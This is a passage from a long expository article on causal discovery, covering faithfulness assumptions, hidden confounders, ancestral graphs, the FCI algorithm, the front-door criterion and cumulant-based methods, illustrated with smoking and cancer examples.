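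X2 and X3 are still dependent. Substituting the first equation into the others gives X2 = N1 + N2 and X3 = N1 − N2 + N3. Suppose each noise term is a coin toss worth +1 or −1. If X2 is 2 or −2, the first two tosses agree, so they cancel in X3, which can only be 1 or −1. If X2 is 0, the first two tosses differ, and X3 can also be 3 or −3. Knowing X2 therefore helps predict the size of X3, though not its sign. Kugler and colleagues use the Darmois–Skitovich theorem to prove that some dependence remains whenever the noise is non-Gaussian. By this theorem, two sums that share independent noise terms can be independent of each other only if the shared terms are Gaussian. No other independence holds among the three variables either, so the distribution is faithful but not covariance-faithful.

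The opposite example resembles the staircase light. One variable affects another only by determining whether the sign of a fair coin toss is flipped. Flipping the sign doesn't change the distribution of a fair toss, so the two variables are independent given the third, even though an arrow joins them. All the correlations and partial correlations happen to be non-zero, so in this case the correct arrows can be found from correlations but not from independence.

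Kugler and colleagues conclude that researchers prefer faithfulness to covariance-faithfulness by convention. Neither condition is testable, and they argue that the classic measure-zero argument supports both equally, because it was formulated for linear Gaussian models, where the two coincide. They also point out that assuming covariance-faithfulness would let researchers use some methods far more widely. The search algorithm FLOP, for instance, uses only correlations. It was introduced for linear models with Gaussian noise, but in its developers' tests it did about as well with non-Gaussian noise.

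The argument is fair as a description of how the field chose its assumptions, but it understates the case for faithfulness. Meek's theorem covers discrete variables, and the theorems of Boeken and colleagues go much further. Faithfulness and covariance-faithfulness also require different things when causes have curved effects. Suppose X1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and X2 and X3 are each the square of X1 plus independent noise with variance 1. The graph is a fork, and X2 and X3 are independent given X1, as the Markov assumption requires. But a linear regression on X1 can't fully remove the effect of its square, so a partial correlation of about 0.18 remains between X2 and X3. An investigator relying on covariance-faithfulness would add an arrow between them that doesn't exist. Most curved effects of a common cause would lead to this mistake, even without a fine balance of coefficients.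 Kugler and colleagues acknowledge that covariance-faithfulness can often fail, and this kind of failure is a principled reason to prefer faithfulness wherever the effects may not be linear.

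## Whether an unmeasured confounder violates faithfulness

Writers on causal discovery sometimes conflate faithfulness with causal sufficiency. In *Comprehensive Review and Empirical Evaluation of Causal Discovery Algorithms for Numerical Data*, Niu, Gao and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 200 articles and tested 29 search algorithms. They define faithfulness as the assumption that "there are no latent or unobserved confounding variables" behind the recorded ones. Their example uses data from a lung cancer ward, though the data would also have to include people without cancer to allow a comparison. On their account, faithfulness holds if no unrecorded factor, such as genetic vulnerability, is linked to both smoking and cancer. Otherwise the apparent effect of smoking may be spurious.

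Niu and colleagues cite Spirtes and Zhang for this, but Spirtes and Zhang define causal sufficiency separately, and then state faithfulness only for causally sufficient sets of variables. Anyone who applies their definition has already assumed that no common cause is missing. Faithfulness adds the assumption that no coincidental cancellation hides a causal influence. Niu and colleagues also list causal sufficiency separately and define it in the usual way, so their list includes the same assumption under two names and omits the one about cancellation.

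The hidden gene makes smoking and cancer dependent although no arrow joins them. This doesn't violate faithfulness, which is a rule about independences. The mix-up may come from their summary of faithfulness as data representing "all and only the true causal links", since a spurious association looks like a failure of "only".

Yi, He and colleagues (2025) treated hidden confounders and unfaithfulness as separate violations in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, where they tested twelve search algorithms on synthetic data that violated various assumptions. To make data unfaithful, they looked for variables that affect another variable both directly and through a third, and adjusted the two effects to cancel out. They scored each algorithm by the number of arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn its graph into the true one.

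In linear systems of ten variables, hidden confounders and cancellation both made the scores worse. In nonlinear systems of the same size, hidden confounders worsened the scores of all six algorithms that Yi and colleagues ran, but cancellation improved five of the six. DAGMA, for example, averaged 13.5 errors with no violation, 18.6 with hidden confounders and 8.6 with cancellation. Yi and colleagues suggest that cancellation makes sparse graphs easier to infer. The figures depend on how many confounders and cancellations they put in, but the two violations can change the same score in opposite directions, so they are clearly distinct.

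### The gene, recorded and unrecorded

The invented population of 10,000 is faithful to its graph, S ← G → C, when the data include the gene. Deleting the gene column leaves investigators with S and C, a pair of variables that is not causally sufficient, but it doesn't change anybody's genes, habits or health, and it doesn't make any effects cancel.

By stipulation, neither smoking nor cancer causes the other in this population, so the true causal graph for S and C alone has no arrow. That graph d-separates them, but they are dependent, so the pair violates the Markov condition for the graph. This does not contradict the causal Markov assumption, which covers only causally sufficient sets of variables. The pair does not violate faithfulness, because a violation requires an independence that the graph does not entail, and the two remaining columns are dependent.

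The two columns are also faithful to the wrong graph, S → C, because it entails no independences and the data contain none. The epidemiologist who concludes that smoking causes cancer has therefore chosen a graph that satisfies both the Markov condition and faithfulness. They could have found the mistake by learning about the gene, but not by checking faithfulness more carefully.

### Four variables that fit no causal graph

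A hidden gene can have stranger effects when investigators record more variables. Suppose that the price of cigarettes affects how much people smoke, and that asbestos causes cancer. The gene still encourages smoking and causes cancer, and smoking is still harmless. Price, gene and asbestos have nothing to do with one another. The causal graph is:

price → smoking ← gene → cancer ← asbestos

The investigators record everything except the gene. D-separation then gives these relations among the four recorded variables:

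| Pair | Independent | Dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Price and smoking | Never | Always |
| Smoking and cancer | Never | Always |
| Cancer and asbestos | Never | Always |
| Price and cancer | Overall, and given asbestos | Whenever smoking is among the variables held fixed |
| Smoking and asbestos | Overall, and given price | Whenever cancer is among the variables held fixed |
| Price and asbestos | Overall, given smoking, and given cancer | Given both smoking and cancer |

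Price and cancer become dependent given smoking because smoking is a collider. Among people who smoke the same amount, those who do so despite a high price are more likely to have the gene, and so more likely to get cancer.

With invented numbers, and each variable again treated as a normally distributed score with mean 0 and variance 1, the causal relations might be:

Smoking = −0.5 × Price + 0.6 × Gene + noise

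Cancer = 0.6 × Gene + 0.5 × Asbestos + noise

Smoking and cancer then have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, all of it spurious. Price and cancer have a correlation of 0 overall, but 0.22 when smoking is held fixed.

No causal graph that contains only the four recorded variables is faithful to this pattern. To see why, suppose there were one.

1. In any causal graph, an arrow joins two variables if and only if no set of the other variables d-separates them. The faithful graph must therefore join price to smoking, smoking to cancer, and cancer to asbestos. It can't join any other pair, because each of the other pairs is independent overall.
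2. Consider price, smoking and cancer. If smoking were the middle of a chain or a fork, the path from price to cancer would be open and the two would be dependent overall. They are independent, so smoking must be a collider: price → smoking ← cancer. The arrow runs from cancer to smoking.
3. Now consider smoking, cancer and asbestos. Smoking and asbestos are independent overall, so by the same reasoning cancer must be a collider: smoking → cancer ← asbestos. The arrow runs from smoking to cancer.
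4. A single arrow can't point both ways, and a pair of opposite arrows would make a loop, which a causal graph can't contain. So there is no such graph.

The full distribution, with the gene included, is faithful to its graph. The trouble comes entirely from leaving the gene out.

The same structure can occur in a well-run experiment. Ali, Richardson and Spirtes (2009), in *Markov Equivalence for Ancestral Graphs*, describe a hypothetical study of AIDS patients that randomises two treatments. One treatment affects whether patients develop an opportunistic infection, and the other affects the progression of the disease. The patients' underlying health, which nobody records, affects both outcomes. Randomisation guarantees that each treatment is independent of the other and of the patients' health, so these independences are not a coincidence.

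### What happens if investigators insist on sufficiency

Richardson and Spirtes (2002), in *Ancestral Graph Markov Models*, work out what an analyst using conventional methods would conclude from such data. The analyst considers only graphs over the recorded variables, with arrows that respect the order in time. Given enough data, the analyst will reject every graph that entails an independence the population lacks. The remaining graph has an extra arrow from the first treatment to an outcome that the treatment doesn't affect.

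In the cigarette example, the analyst might first try price → smoking → cancer ← asbestos. This entails that price and cancer are independent given smoking, but their correlation is then 0.22, so the analyst has to add an arrow from price to cancer. Regressing cancer on the other recorded variables gives the strengths of the arrows:

Cancer = 0.48 × Smoking + 0.24 × Price + 0.5 × Asbestos + noise

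According to this equation, smoking causes cancer, and higher cigarette prices also cause it directly. Higher prices reduce smoking too, which lowers cancer by 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24. The two supposed effects of price cancel exactly, so price and cancer are independent overall. In fact, neither smoking nor price affects cancer in this example.

A hidden confounder can make the observed distribution unfaithful to the analyst's graph even when no causal paths cancel in the population. Someone who assumed the graph was correct would report a violation of faithfulness, when the assumption that failed was causal sufficiency.

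The recorded data can't show which assumption failed. Suppose there were a second population with no gene, in which the analyst's equation held exactly. Since everything is normally distributed, the four recorded variables would have exactly the same distribution in both populations. An investigator certain that there are no hidden common causes therefore has to accept the cancellation, while one certain of faithfulness has to accept a hidden common cause.

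The hidden gene seems the better explanation because it doesn't need two numbers to match. There is also no obvious way for the price of cigarettes to cause cancer except by changing what people smoke. But this second reason relies on knowledge about cigarettes, and investigators studying less familiar variables might not have similar knowledge.

### Two-headed edges

The proof required an arrowhead at smoking and an arrowhead at cancer on the same edge. A two-headed edge has both:

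price → smoking ↔ cancer ← asbestos

Richardson and Spirtes call graphs of this kind ancestral graphs. An arrowhead at a variable means that the variable does not directly or indirectly cause the variable at the other end of the edge. So smoking ↔ cancer means that neither causes the other and that a hidden common cause accounts for the association. Some search algorithms can output such edges.

The rule for reading independences off these graphs is called m-separation. It works like d-separation, except that a collider is any variable on a path where two arrowheads meet, including the arrowheads of two-headed edges. Smoking is a collider on the path from price to cancer because it has one arrowhead from price and another from the two-headed edge, so the path is blocked unless someone conditions on smoking. Cancer blocks the path from smoking to asbestos in the same way. The path from price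 to asbestos passes through both colliders, so it opens only when someone conditions on both. The graph therefore reproduces every row of the table without any cancellation.

An alternative is to draw the gene itself as an extra variable with no data. Richardson and Spirtes accept this where researchers know a lot about the process that produced the data, but advise against it elsewhere. Researchers could add any number of hidden variables, so infinitely many graphs are available for the same recorded variables. The data may not determine the strengths of the arrows, and conclusions can be very sensitive to assumptions about the hidden variables. An ancestral graph avoids these problems by leaving out the hidden variables and keeping the independences they produce. It loses some information, however, because different causal graphs can lead to the same ancestral graph.

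The cigarette example is an instance of a general result. *Faithfulness of Probability Distributions and Graphs* (2017) applies faithfulness to graphs with two-headed edges and proves that such graphs always suffice. If the full distribution is faithful to a causal graph, then the distribution of the recorded variables is faithful to the ancestral graph derived from it.

Boeken and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a slightly different kind of graph, called a latent projection. To construct one, they start with the full causal graph and remove the hidden variables:

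- They draw an arrow from A to B if A causes B directly or through hidden variables only.
- They draw a two-headed edge between A and B if a hidden variable causes both, directly or through other hidden variables.

A pair of variables can have both a directed and a bidirected edge. For example, if the gene caused both smoking and cancer, and smoking also caused cancer, the projection onto smoking and cancer would contain S → C and S ↔ C. An ancestral graph would contain only S → C, because it allows only one edge per pair.

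The projection entails exactly the same independences among the recorded variables as the full graph. From this, Boeken and colleagues show that hiding variables never creates a violation of faithfulness to the projection. If the recorded variables have an independence that the projection doesn't entail, the full graph doesn't entail it either, so the full distribution was already unfaithful. Their theorems that faithfulness is typical therefore extend to systems with hidden variables.

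Defining faithfulness more narrowly could justify the loose usage in some cases, but not in the standard example of a confounder. Under the narrower definition, faithfulness holds only if some ordinary causal graph over the recorded variables entails exactly the independences in the data. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, note that hidden variables can make this impossible, as they do in the cigarette example. But in the illustration that Niu and colleagues give, where only smoking and cancer are recorded and genetic vulnerability is hidden, the ordinary graph S → C fits the data, so faithfulness is not violated.

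### A confounder that hides a real effect

A confounder can take part in a genuine violation if its contribution cancels a real effect. Robins and colleagues give an example in which X is the number of cigarettes a person smokes in a year, Y is a later measure of disease, and Z stands for all the possible common causes of the two. Each variable has mean 0 and variance 1, and everything is normally distributed:

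X = aZ + noise

Y = bX + cZ + noise

The direct effect of smoking on disease is b. The covariance of X and Y, which for standardised variables equals their correlation, has a part from this effect and a part from the confounder:

cov(X, Y) = b × var(X) + c × cov(Z, X) = b + ac

Suppose smoking (X) affects disease (Y) with coefficient b = 0.72, and an unmeasured confounder Z affects smoking with coefficient a = 0.9 and disease with coefficient c = −0.8. An intervention that raised smoking by one standard deviation would then raise disease by 0.72 standard deviations. But Z increases smoking and reduces disease, so it contributes 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.72 to their correlation, bringing the total to 0. Heavy smokers and non-smokers therefore have the same average level of disease, and an investigator who records only X and Y will find them independent.

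In the gene story, the confounder produced an association without a causal effect. Here smoking does cause disease, but the two are not associated, so an investigator who assumes faithfulness will conclude that smoking doesn't cause disease and miss a large danger.

This population violates faithfulness whether or not anyone records Z. The graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it entails no independences, but smoking and disease are independent. Recording Z would still help an investigator who knew that it was a common cause. With Z held fixed, smoking and disease have a correlation of about 0.32, and a regression of disease on smoking and Z recovers the true effect of 0.72. An investigator who relied on the independences alone would make the same mistake as with the contraceptive pill, and conclude that smoking and disease both cause Z.

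As with the pill, an exact cancellation has zero probability if a, b and c come from a smooth distribution, but someone may have chosen their values. Suppose a doctor estimates how high each patient's blood pressure would be without treatment, and prescribes just enough of a drug to bring the estimate down to normal. The patient's final blood pressure then differs from normal only by the error in the estimate. If the doctor makes the best possible use of the available information, the errors are uncorrelated with the estimates, and therefore with the doses. Dose and final blood pressure are then uncorrelated, although the drug works as intended. The confounder is the severity of the patient's condition, and its effect cancels the drug's because the doctor sets the dose to offset it.

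### What each assumption allows investigators to conclude

Robins and colleagues also use the example of X, Y and Z to work out what investigators can infer when Z is hidden. They assume Z comes before X and X comes before Y. This order allows three arrows, Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y, and so eight graphs. X and Y are d-separated in three of them: the graph with no arrows, the one with only Z → X, and the one with only Z → Y. Of the other five, four include X → Y, and the fifth is the fork X ← Z → Y.

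If investigators assume faithfulness and find that X and Y are independent, they can conclude that X does not cause Y without first ruling out hidden confounders. If they find that X and Y are dependent, the procedure that Robins and colleagues describe returns "no conclusion", because the association might come from a hidden confounder.

Without faithfulness, investigators can't infer anything about the effect from independence. In the linear model, for any effect b, a confounder with ac = −b would hide it. To infer a cause from an association, though, investigators need causal sufficiency, because it rules out unmeasured common causes.

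The assumptions can hold or fail in any combination. In the table below, faithfulness refers to the full causal graph, including any hidden variables.

| | Faithfulness holds | Faithfulness fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal sufficiency holds** | Smoking, cancer and the gene, all recorded. Investigators who adjust for the gene correctly find that smoking is harmless. | The pill, pregnancy and thrombosis, all recorded. The pill's two effects cancel, so it looks unrelated to thrombosis. |
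| **Causal sufficiency fails** | Smoking and cancer, with the gene hidden. Harmless smoking looks harmful. | Smoking and disease, with Z hidden, b = 0.72 and ac = −0.72. Harmful smoking looks harmless. |

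## What observational data can show when confounders may be hidden

Investigators who record only smoking and cancer, when a hidden gene may affect both, are in the position that Robins and colleagues describe. Under faithfulness, independence would show that smoking is harmless, but dependence would support no conclusion about the size of the effect or even its sign. In the linear model of the previous section, a correlation of 0.36 could mean that smoking has an effect of 0.36 and there is no gene. It could also mean that smoking has no effect and the gene has an effect of 0.6 on both smoking and cancer. Or smoking might be protective, with an effect of −0.36, while the gene has an effect of 0.9 on smoking and a direct effect of 0.8 on cancer.

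Researchers often infer from an independence between two variables that one has no effect on the other, without mentioning faithfulness. Robins and colleagues point out that researchers who drop a variable from a study because its regression coefficient is small are treating a conditional independence as a sign of no effect.

### How the FCI algorithm works

Recording more variables can help, even if the gene stays hidden. Spirtes and colleagues designed the Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI) for this situation. It relies on the Markov and faithfulness assumptions for the full graph, hidden variables included, but doesn't require causal sufficiency. Suppose for now that every independence test gives the right answer, as it would with unlimited data. FCI then works like this:

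1. Draw an edge between every pair of recorded variables.
2. For each pair, look for a set of other variables given which the two are independent. Try the empty set first, then larger and larger sets of variables that still share an edge with one of the pair. If a set works, remove the edge and make a note of the set.
3. Put a circle at both ends of every remaining edge, meaning "not yet known".
4. Look for colliders. Suppose edges join A to B and B to C, but not A to C. If B is not in the set that separated A from C, put an arrowhead at B on both edges.
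5. Use these provisional colliders to find more distant variables that might separate a pair, and test those too. Then reset all the marks to circles and repeat step 4.
6. Apply further rules until no more marks change.

Step 4 uses the same reasoning about colliders as the pill example. Step 5 is needed only because some variables may be hidden. In an ordinary causal graph, if any set separates two variables, the direct causes of one of them also separate them. This can fail when there are hidden common causes. Spirtes and colleagues give an example with seven recorded variables in which two variables become independent only given a set that includes a variable with no edge to either. An algorithm that tested only neighbours would leave a false edge between the two.

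The most useful rule in step 6 applies when the edge between A and B has an arrowhead at B, and B is joined to C but A is not. If B is not a collider between A and C, the edge between B and C can't have an arrowhead at B, so it must be B → C. Another rule prevents loops: if a chain of arrows leads from A to B, any edge between A and B gets an arrowhead at B.

Spirtes and colleagues did not know whether their rules always extracted everything that the independences imply. According to Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, a set of rules that Zhang published in 2008 does. The output is a partial ancestral graph, which shows what the independences settle about causation and marks the rest with circles. If the investigators haven't selected their sample by a common effect, its edges have these meanings:

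| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B, directly or indirectly. There may also be a hidden confounder. |
| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other. They have a hidden common cause. |
| A o→ B | B does not cause A. A may cause B, they may have a hidden common cause, or both. |
| A o–o B | The direction is unknown, and so is whether there is a hidden common cause. |

### Three runs on smoking and cancer

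The first run uses the example of cigarette prices and asbestos from the previous section, where the gene is hidden and smoking is harmless:

price → smoking ← gene → cancer ← asbestos

FCI begins with six edges among the four recorded variables. It removes the edges between price and cancer, smoking and asbestos, and price and asbestos, because each of these pairs is independent with nothing held fixed. This leaves a line from price to smoking to cancer to asbestos. Step 4 then makes smoking and cancer colliders, for the reasons given in the previous section. The result is:

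price o→ smoking ↔ cancer ←o asbestos

Smoking and cancer are both colliders, so the rule for non-colliders doesn't apply, and the two circles remain. The graph correctly shows that smoking doesn't cause cancer and that they share a hidden common cause. Data on smoking and cancer alone could not support this conclusion. The circle next to price is also correct, because a hidden common cause of price and smoking would produce the same independences.

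In the second run, smoking also causes cancer, and everything else stays the same. Price and cancer are now dependent, because price affects smoking and smoking affects cancer. Holding smoking fixed blocks that route but opens another, price → smoking ← gene → cancer. No set of recorded variables separates price from cancer, so FCI keeps the edge between them and removes only the other two.

Neither smoking nor price has an edge to asbestos, and cancer is not in the set that separated either of them from it. FCI therefore puts an arrowhead at cancer on all three of its edges. It can't apply the collider rule at smoking, because price and cancer share an edge. The final graph has these edges:

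- smoking o→ cancer
- price o→ cancer
- asbestos o→ cancer
- price o–o smoking

The algorithm can show that cancer doesn't cause smoking, but not whether smoking causes cancer, because the same independences would hold if smoking were harmless, the gene affected both smoking and cancer, and price affected cancer by some other route. Investigators who knew that price could affect cancer only through smoking could rule out this alternative. Studies that use genetic variants in place of prices depend on similar knowledge.

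The edge between price and cancer is easy to misread, since price has no direct effect on cancer in this example. The edge comes from an inducing path, a term that *ASP-based Discovery of Semi-Markovian Causal Models under Weaker Assumptions* (Zhalama, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) takes from earlier work. Every recorded variable along such a path is both a collider and a cause of one of the endpoints, so no choice of recorded variables can block it. Spirtes and colleagues describe an imaginary chemist who makes this mistake. Two reagents form an intermediate substance, which becomes the final product. The chemist adjusts statistically for the amount of the intermediate, finds that the reagents are still correlated with the product, and announces a second, direct reaction. Another chemist chemically blocks the intermediate instead, and the correlation disappears. The first chemist had still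 found a correlation because impurities affected both the intermediate and the product.

The third run has no confounder. Smoking causes cancer, and the investigators record two unrelated causes of smoking, the price of cigarettes and whether the person's parents smoked. FCI finds that:

- price and parents' smoking are independent with nothing held fixed;
- price and cancer are independent given smoking;
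- parents' smoking and cancer are independent given smoking.

Three edges remain, joining smoking to each of the other variables. Smoking is not in the set that separated price from parents' smoking, so it is a collider between them, and both of their edges get arrowheads at smoking. But smoking is in the set that separated price from cancer, so it is not a collider between them. Since the edge from price already has an arrowhead at smoking, the edge to cancer must be smoking → cancer.

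This four-variable pattern also rules out a hidden confounder of smoking and cancer. Suppose price has an effect of −0.5 on smoking, parents' smoking has an effect of 0.4 on smoking, and smoking has an effect of 0.4 on cancer, all in standardised units. Price and cancer then have a correlation of −0.2, which drops to 0 when smoking is held fixed. If an unmeasured gene also has an effect of 0.6 on smoking and 0.5 on cancer, the correlation between price and cancer is still −0.2, but it becomes 0.24 when smoking is held fixed. FCI would then keep the edges from price and parents' smoking to cancer, and would mark the edge between smoking and cancer as o–o. Without the gene, the investigators can conclude both that smoking causes cancer and that the observed association measures its effect.

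One recorded cause of smoking is not enough. With only price, smoking and cancer, FCI would return price o–o smoking o–o cancer, which allows cancer to cause smoking and smoking to affect price. With the second cause, FCI can place an arrowhead at smoking. Investigators who know that a person's smoking doesn't affect the price can add the arrowhead themselves. Spirtes and colleagues therefore advise anyone who wants to know whether A causes B to record possible causes of A, as well as variables that might lie between A and B.

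FCI's certification that the arrow from smoking to cancer is unconfounded relies on faithfulness. If the gene were a confounder, price and parents' smoking could each have a direct effect on cancer of exactly the right size to hide it, and FCI would wrongly report no confounder. This would take two separate coincidences. In practice, it is also hard to find suitable causes of smoking. Parents who smoke also expose their children to smoke and pass on their genes, so their smoking would probably remain associated with cancer among people who smoke the same amount. FCI could then no longer certify the arrow.

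Spirtes and colleagues illustrate the FCI algorithm with a larger imaginary system, in which genotype and environmental pollution are hidden. The seven recorded variables include income and parents' smoking, two causes that collide at smoking. Given the correct independences, FCI finds that smoking causes damage to the cilia (the tiny hairs that clear the airways) and affects lung capacity. It also finds that cilia damage and heart disease share a hidden cause and that neither causes the other. It can't determine whether income affects smoking or merely shares a cause with it.

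FCI's conclusions don't strictly require full faithfulness. Zhalama and colleagues prove that whenever some graph is faithful to the data, each of three weaker assumptions rules out exactly the same graphs as faithfulness does. One of them requires only that two variables joined by an inducing path be dependent no matter which other variables are held fixed.

### Using tar to get around the gene

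Background knowledge about a mechanism can sometimes identify an effect when the independences don't. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, showed how to do this using tar in the lungs. Suppose the causal graph is smoking → tar → cancer, with a hidden gene that causes both smoking and cancer. The method, called the front-door criterion, requires three things:

- smoking affects cancer only through tar;
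- smoking and tar have no confounder;
- adjusting for smoking removes all confounding between tar and cancer.

Investigators can then work out the effect in two stages. The effect of smoking on tar is simply the observed difference in tar between smokers and non-smokers, because the gene doesn't affect tar except through smoking. Tar and cancer are confounded along the path tar ← smoking ← gene → cancer, but conditioning on smoking blocks it. Combining the two stages gives:

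P(C | do(S = s)) = Σ P(t | s) × [Σ P(C | s′, t) P(s′)]

The outer sum runs over the levels of tar, t. The inner sum runs over smoking status, s′, and gives the risk of cancer if everyone had that level of tar. The gene doesn't appear in the formula.

The earlier example from Vafa, in which smoking turned out to be mildly protective, uses these fictional data of Pearl's:

| Group | Share of population | Cancer |
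|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers without tar | 47.5% | 10% |
| Non-smokers with tar | 2.5% | 5% |
| Smokers without tar | 2.5% | 90% |
| Smokers with tar | 47.5% | 85% |

Half the population smokes. If everyone had tar, the cancer risk would be 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 5% = 45%. If nobody had tar, it would be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%. If everyone smoked, 95% of people would have tar, compared with 5% if nobody smoked. The cancer risk would therefore be 0.95 × 45% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 45%, if everyone smoked, and about 50% if nobody did.

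This result depends heavily on the two small groups. A sample of 1,000 people would include about 25 smokers without tar and 25 non-smokers with it, and the investigators need both groups to separate the effect of tar from that of the gene. If all smokers and no non-smokers had tar, both groups would be empty, and the investigators couldn't calculate the risks used in the formula.

The assumptions are also doubtful for real smoking, as Imbens (2019) explains in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*. The statistician David Freedman objected that the gene might affect tar deposits as well, that smoking might cause cancer in other ways, and that nobody can measure tar accurately in living people. Imbens adds that a hazardous workplace might cause both tar deposits and cancer. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl replied, "I have no quarrel with Freedman's criticism in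 this particular example", and deferred to cancer specialists.

The front-door formula can underestimate the harm of smoking if smoking also causes cancer by a route that bypasses tar. In a linear model, suppose smoking has an effect of 0.8 on tar, tar has an effect of 0.2 on cancer, and smoking has a further effect of 0.3 on cancer by the other route. The true total effect is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.46, but the formula gives only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

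Data on smoking, tar and cancer can't show that the front-door assumptions are false, because any pattern among the three is compatible with them. Bhattacharya and Nabi (2022), in *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints*, show that a fourth variable can make the assumptions testable. Their example adds an earlier history of high blood pressure to data on smoking, current high blood pressure and heart disease. For each kind of history, investigators hold current blood pressure fixed and average the risk of heart disease over the smoking habits of people with that history. If the front-door assumptions hold, and history has no separate effect on heart disease, this average is the same for every history. If smoking also damages the heart directly, the average will generally differ between histories, because people with different histories have different smoking habits.

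The test assumes that the extra variable is not an effect of smoking, that it is associated with smoking, and that it is associated with heart disease once smoking and current blood pressure are known. Bhattacharya and Nabi also need a stronger version of faithfulness, which excludes coincidental independences both in the observed distribution and in the distributions that would follow an intervention. So investigators can check the knowledge about mechanisms against data, but only by making a stronger assumption about cancellation.

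The front-door method has seen little use. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) reports renewed interest and some recent applications in epidemiology, but describes real applications as limited. Imbens discusses a study of a job training programme that people sometimes cite as an example. In that study, signing up affects earnings through actual enrolment, but its authors say that the assumptions don't hold for such programmes. Imbens's scepticism seems justified, because although the formula is correct, the missing arrows have to be defended in each application, and even the method's supporters don't defend them for smoking.

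### What correlations and skewed data can add

Hidden causes can leave patterns in data other than independences. Suppose a hidden disease causes four symptoms, with effects of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and nothing else connects them. Every pair of symptoms is dependent whatever the investigators hold fixed, so FCI returns a graph full of circles. But the correlation between two symptoms is the product of their two effects. The correlation of the first two symptoms times that of the last two (0.72 × 0.42) therefore equals the correlation of the first and third times that of the second and fourth (0.63 × 0.48). Both products are about 0.302. The psychologist Charles Spearman studied equalities like this early in the twentieth century, and Spirtes and colleagues use them to look for hidden common causes in linear systems.

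The shape of a distribution can also help show which of two variables causes the other. Suppose X causes Y, the relation is linear and there are no confounders. If an investigator predicts Y from X, the errors are independent of X. If the investigator predicts X from Y, the errors are uncorrelated with Y but still dependent on it, unless the noise is Gaussian. LiNGAM, a method introduced in 2006, uses this asymmetry to find the direction of causation, but as Ni explains, the basic version fails when there are hidden confounders.

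Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Causal Direction under an Arbitrary Number of Latent Confounders*, extend the idea using cumulants. These are numbers that describe a distribution, such as its variance and its skewness, and for a Gaussian distribution all of them beyond the variance are zero. The simplest case has no confounder. Let Y = 0.5X + noise, where X and the noise are equally skewed and both have mean 0. With a suitable amount of skew, the averages of four products are:

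| Product | X³ | X²Y | XY² | Y³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.25 |

One can test whether X causes Y by multiplying the average of X³ by the average of XY², then subtracting the square of the average of X²Y. This gives 2 × 0.5 − 1² = 0. Swapping X and Y gives 2.25 × 1 − 0.5² = 2. The result is zero only in the true causal direction, because X contains one source of randomness while Y contains two.

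A hidden confounder adds another source of randomness to both variables. Chen and colleagues use larger tables of cumulants to compare how many independent sources each variable contains. Y contains one more source than X if X causes Y, and the same number if neither causes the other. In principle, two recorded variables can therefore be enough to distinguish a causal effect from pure confounding, which independence tests can't do.

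The method needs higher powers of the data for each extra confounder, with fifth-order cumulants for one and seventh-order cumulants for two. A few extreme values can dominate these cumulants. In simulations with 5,000 to 50,000 observations, the method found the right causal direction every time without confounders, 89–96% of the time with one, and 72–87% of the time with two. With one confounder, a standard method that assumes there are none was right at most 15% of the time.

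These simulations always included a real effect between the two variables, so the accuracy figures measure how well the method distinguishes X → Y from Y → X. For smoking and cancer, the question is whether there is any effect, since nobody doubts the direction. The method also assumes linear relations, which don't suit a yes-or-no outcome like cancer. Ni points out that although discrete variables are not Gaussian, this alone doesn't make methods like LiNGAM applicable to them.

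The method also needs an assumption much like faithfulness. Suppose that smoking is harmless, and write

Smoking = A + B

Cancer = A + noise

where A is the gene's contribution and B is everything else that affects smoking. Since A equals smoking minus B, the second equation could equally be

Cancer = Smoking − B + noise

On this reading, smoking causes cancer, the gene affects cancer only by making people smoke, and B is a hidden confounder that increases smoking but also protects against cancer by exactly enough to offset the harm from the extra smoking. Both readings produce the same data, whatever the distributions of A and B. Chen and colleagues exclude this one by assuming that every hidden confounder has a non-zero total effect on both variables. Non-Gaussian data can therefore replace some of the extra variables that FCI needs, but researchers must still assume that effects don't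 cancel.

### How often programs find hidden confounders

In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) trained a neural network on artificial data sets to predict causal arrows and, separately, which pairs of variables have a hidden common cause. They tested how well it finds such pairs when the answer is known, comparing it with FCI and with CDFM, another neural network trained in advance for causal discovery.

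They scored each method by F1, which combines the proportion of flagged pairs that are confounded with the proportion of confounded pairs that the method flags. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and a method for which both proportions were one in five would score 0.2.

| Test | FCI | CDFM | FoundCause |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data of the kind FoundCause was trained on | 0.197 | 0.111 | 0.299 |
| Five networks with 15% of variables hidden, all of them hubs | 0.202 | 0.126 | 0.152 |
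| Fourteen benchmark data sets with a random 15% of variables hidden | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.087 |

A hub here is a variable that directly causes at least two others. Hiding variables at random gives lower scores, probably in part because many of the hidden variables affect only one other variable. Hiding those creates no confounding, so there are fewer confounded pairs to find.

Even when FCI's output is correct, it misses some confounded pairs. Ancestral graphs allow only one edge per pair, so FCI can't flag a pair as confounded if one variable also causes the other. When Blöbaum and colleagues repeated the scoring without pairs in which one variable causes the other, FCI's score with hidden hubs rose only from 0.202 to 0.228, so this limit accounts for little of the difficulty. The best score with random hiding rose from 0.087 to 0.158.

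FoundCause was much better at finding arrows, with an average F1 of 0.531 on the fourteen benchmarks. When Blöbaum and colleagues removed the part of the network that predicts confounders and retrained it, that score rose to 0.571. If one of these programs does not flag a pair of variables as confounded, an investigator therefore has little reason to think that the pair is unconfounded.

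## Near-cancellations and the limits of finite samples

The FCI runs in the previous section assumed that every independence test gives the right answer. But a test can only show that a correlation is too small to distinguish from zero in the sample. Faithfulness rules out exact cancellations, which have zero probability anyway if causal strengths come from a smooth distribution. It still allows near-cancellations, which an investigator with a finite sample can easily mistake for independence.

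### A large effect behind a correlation of 0.01

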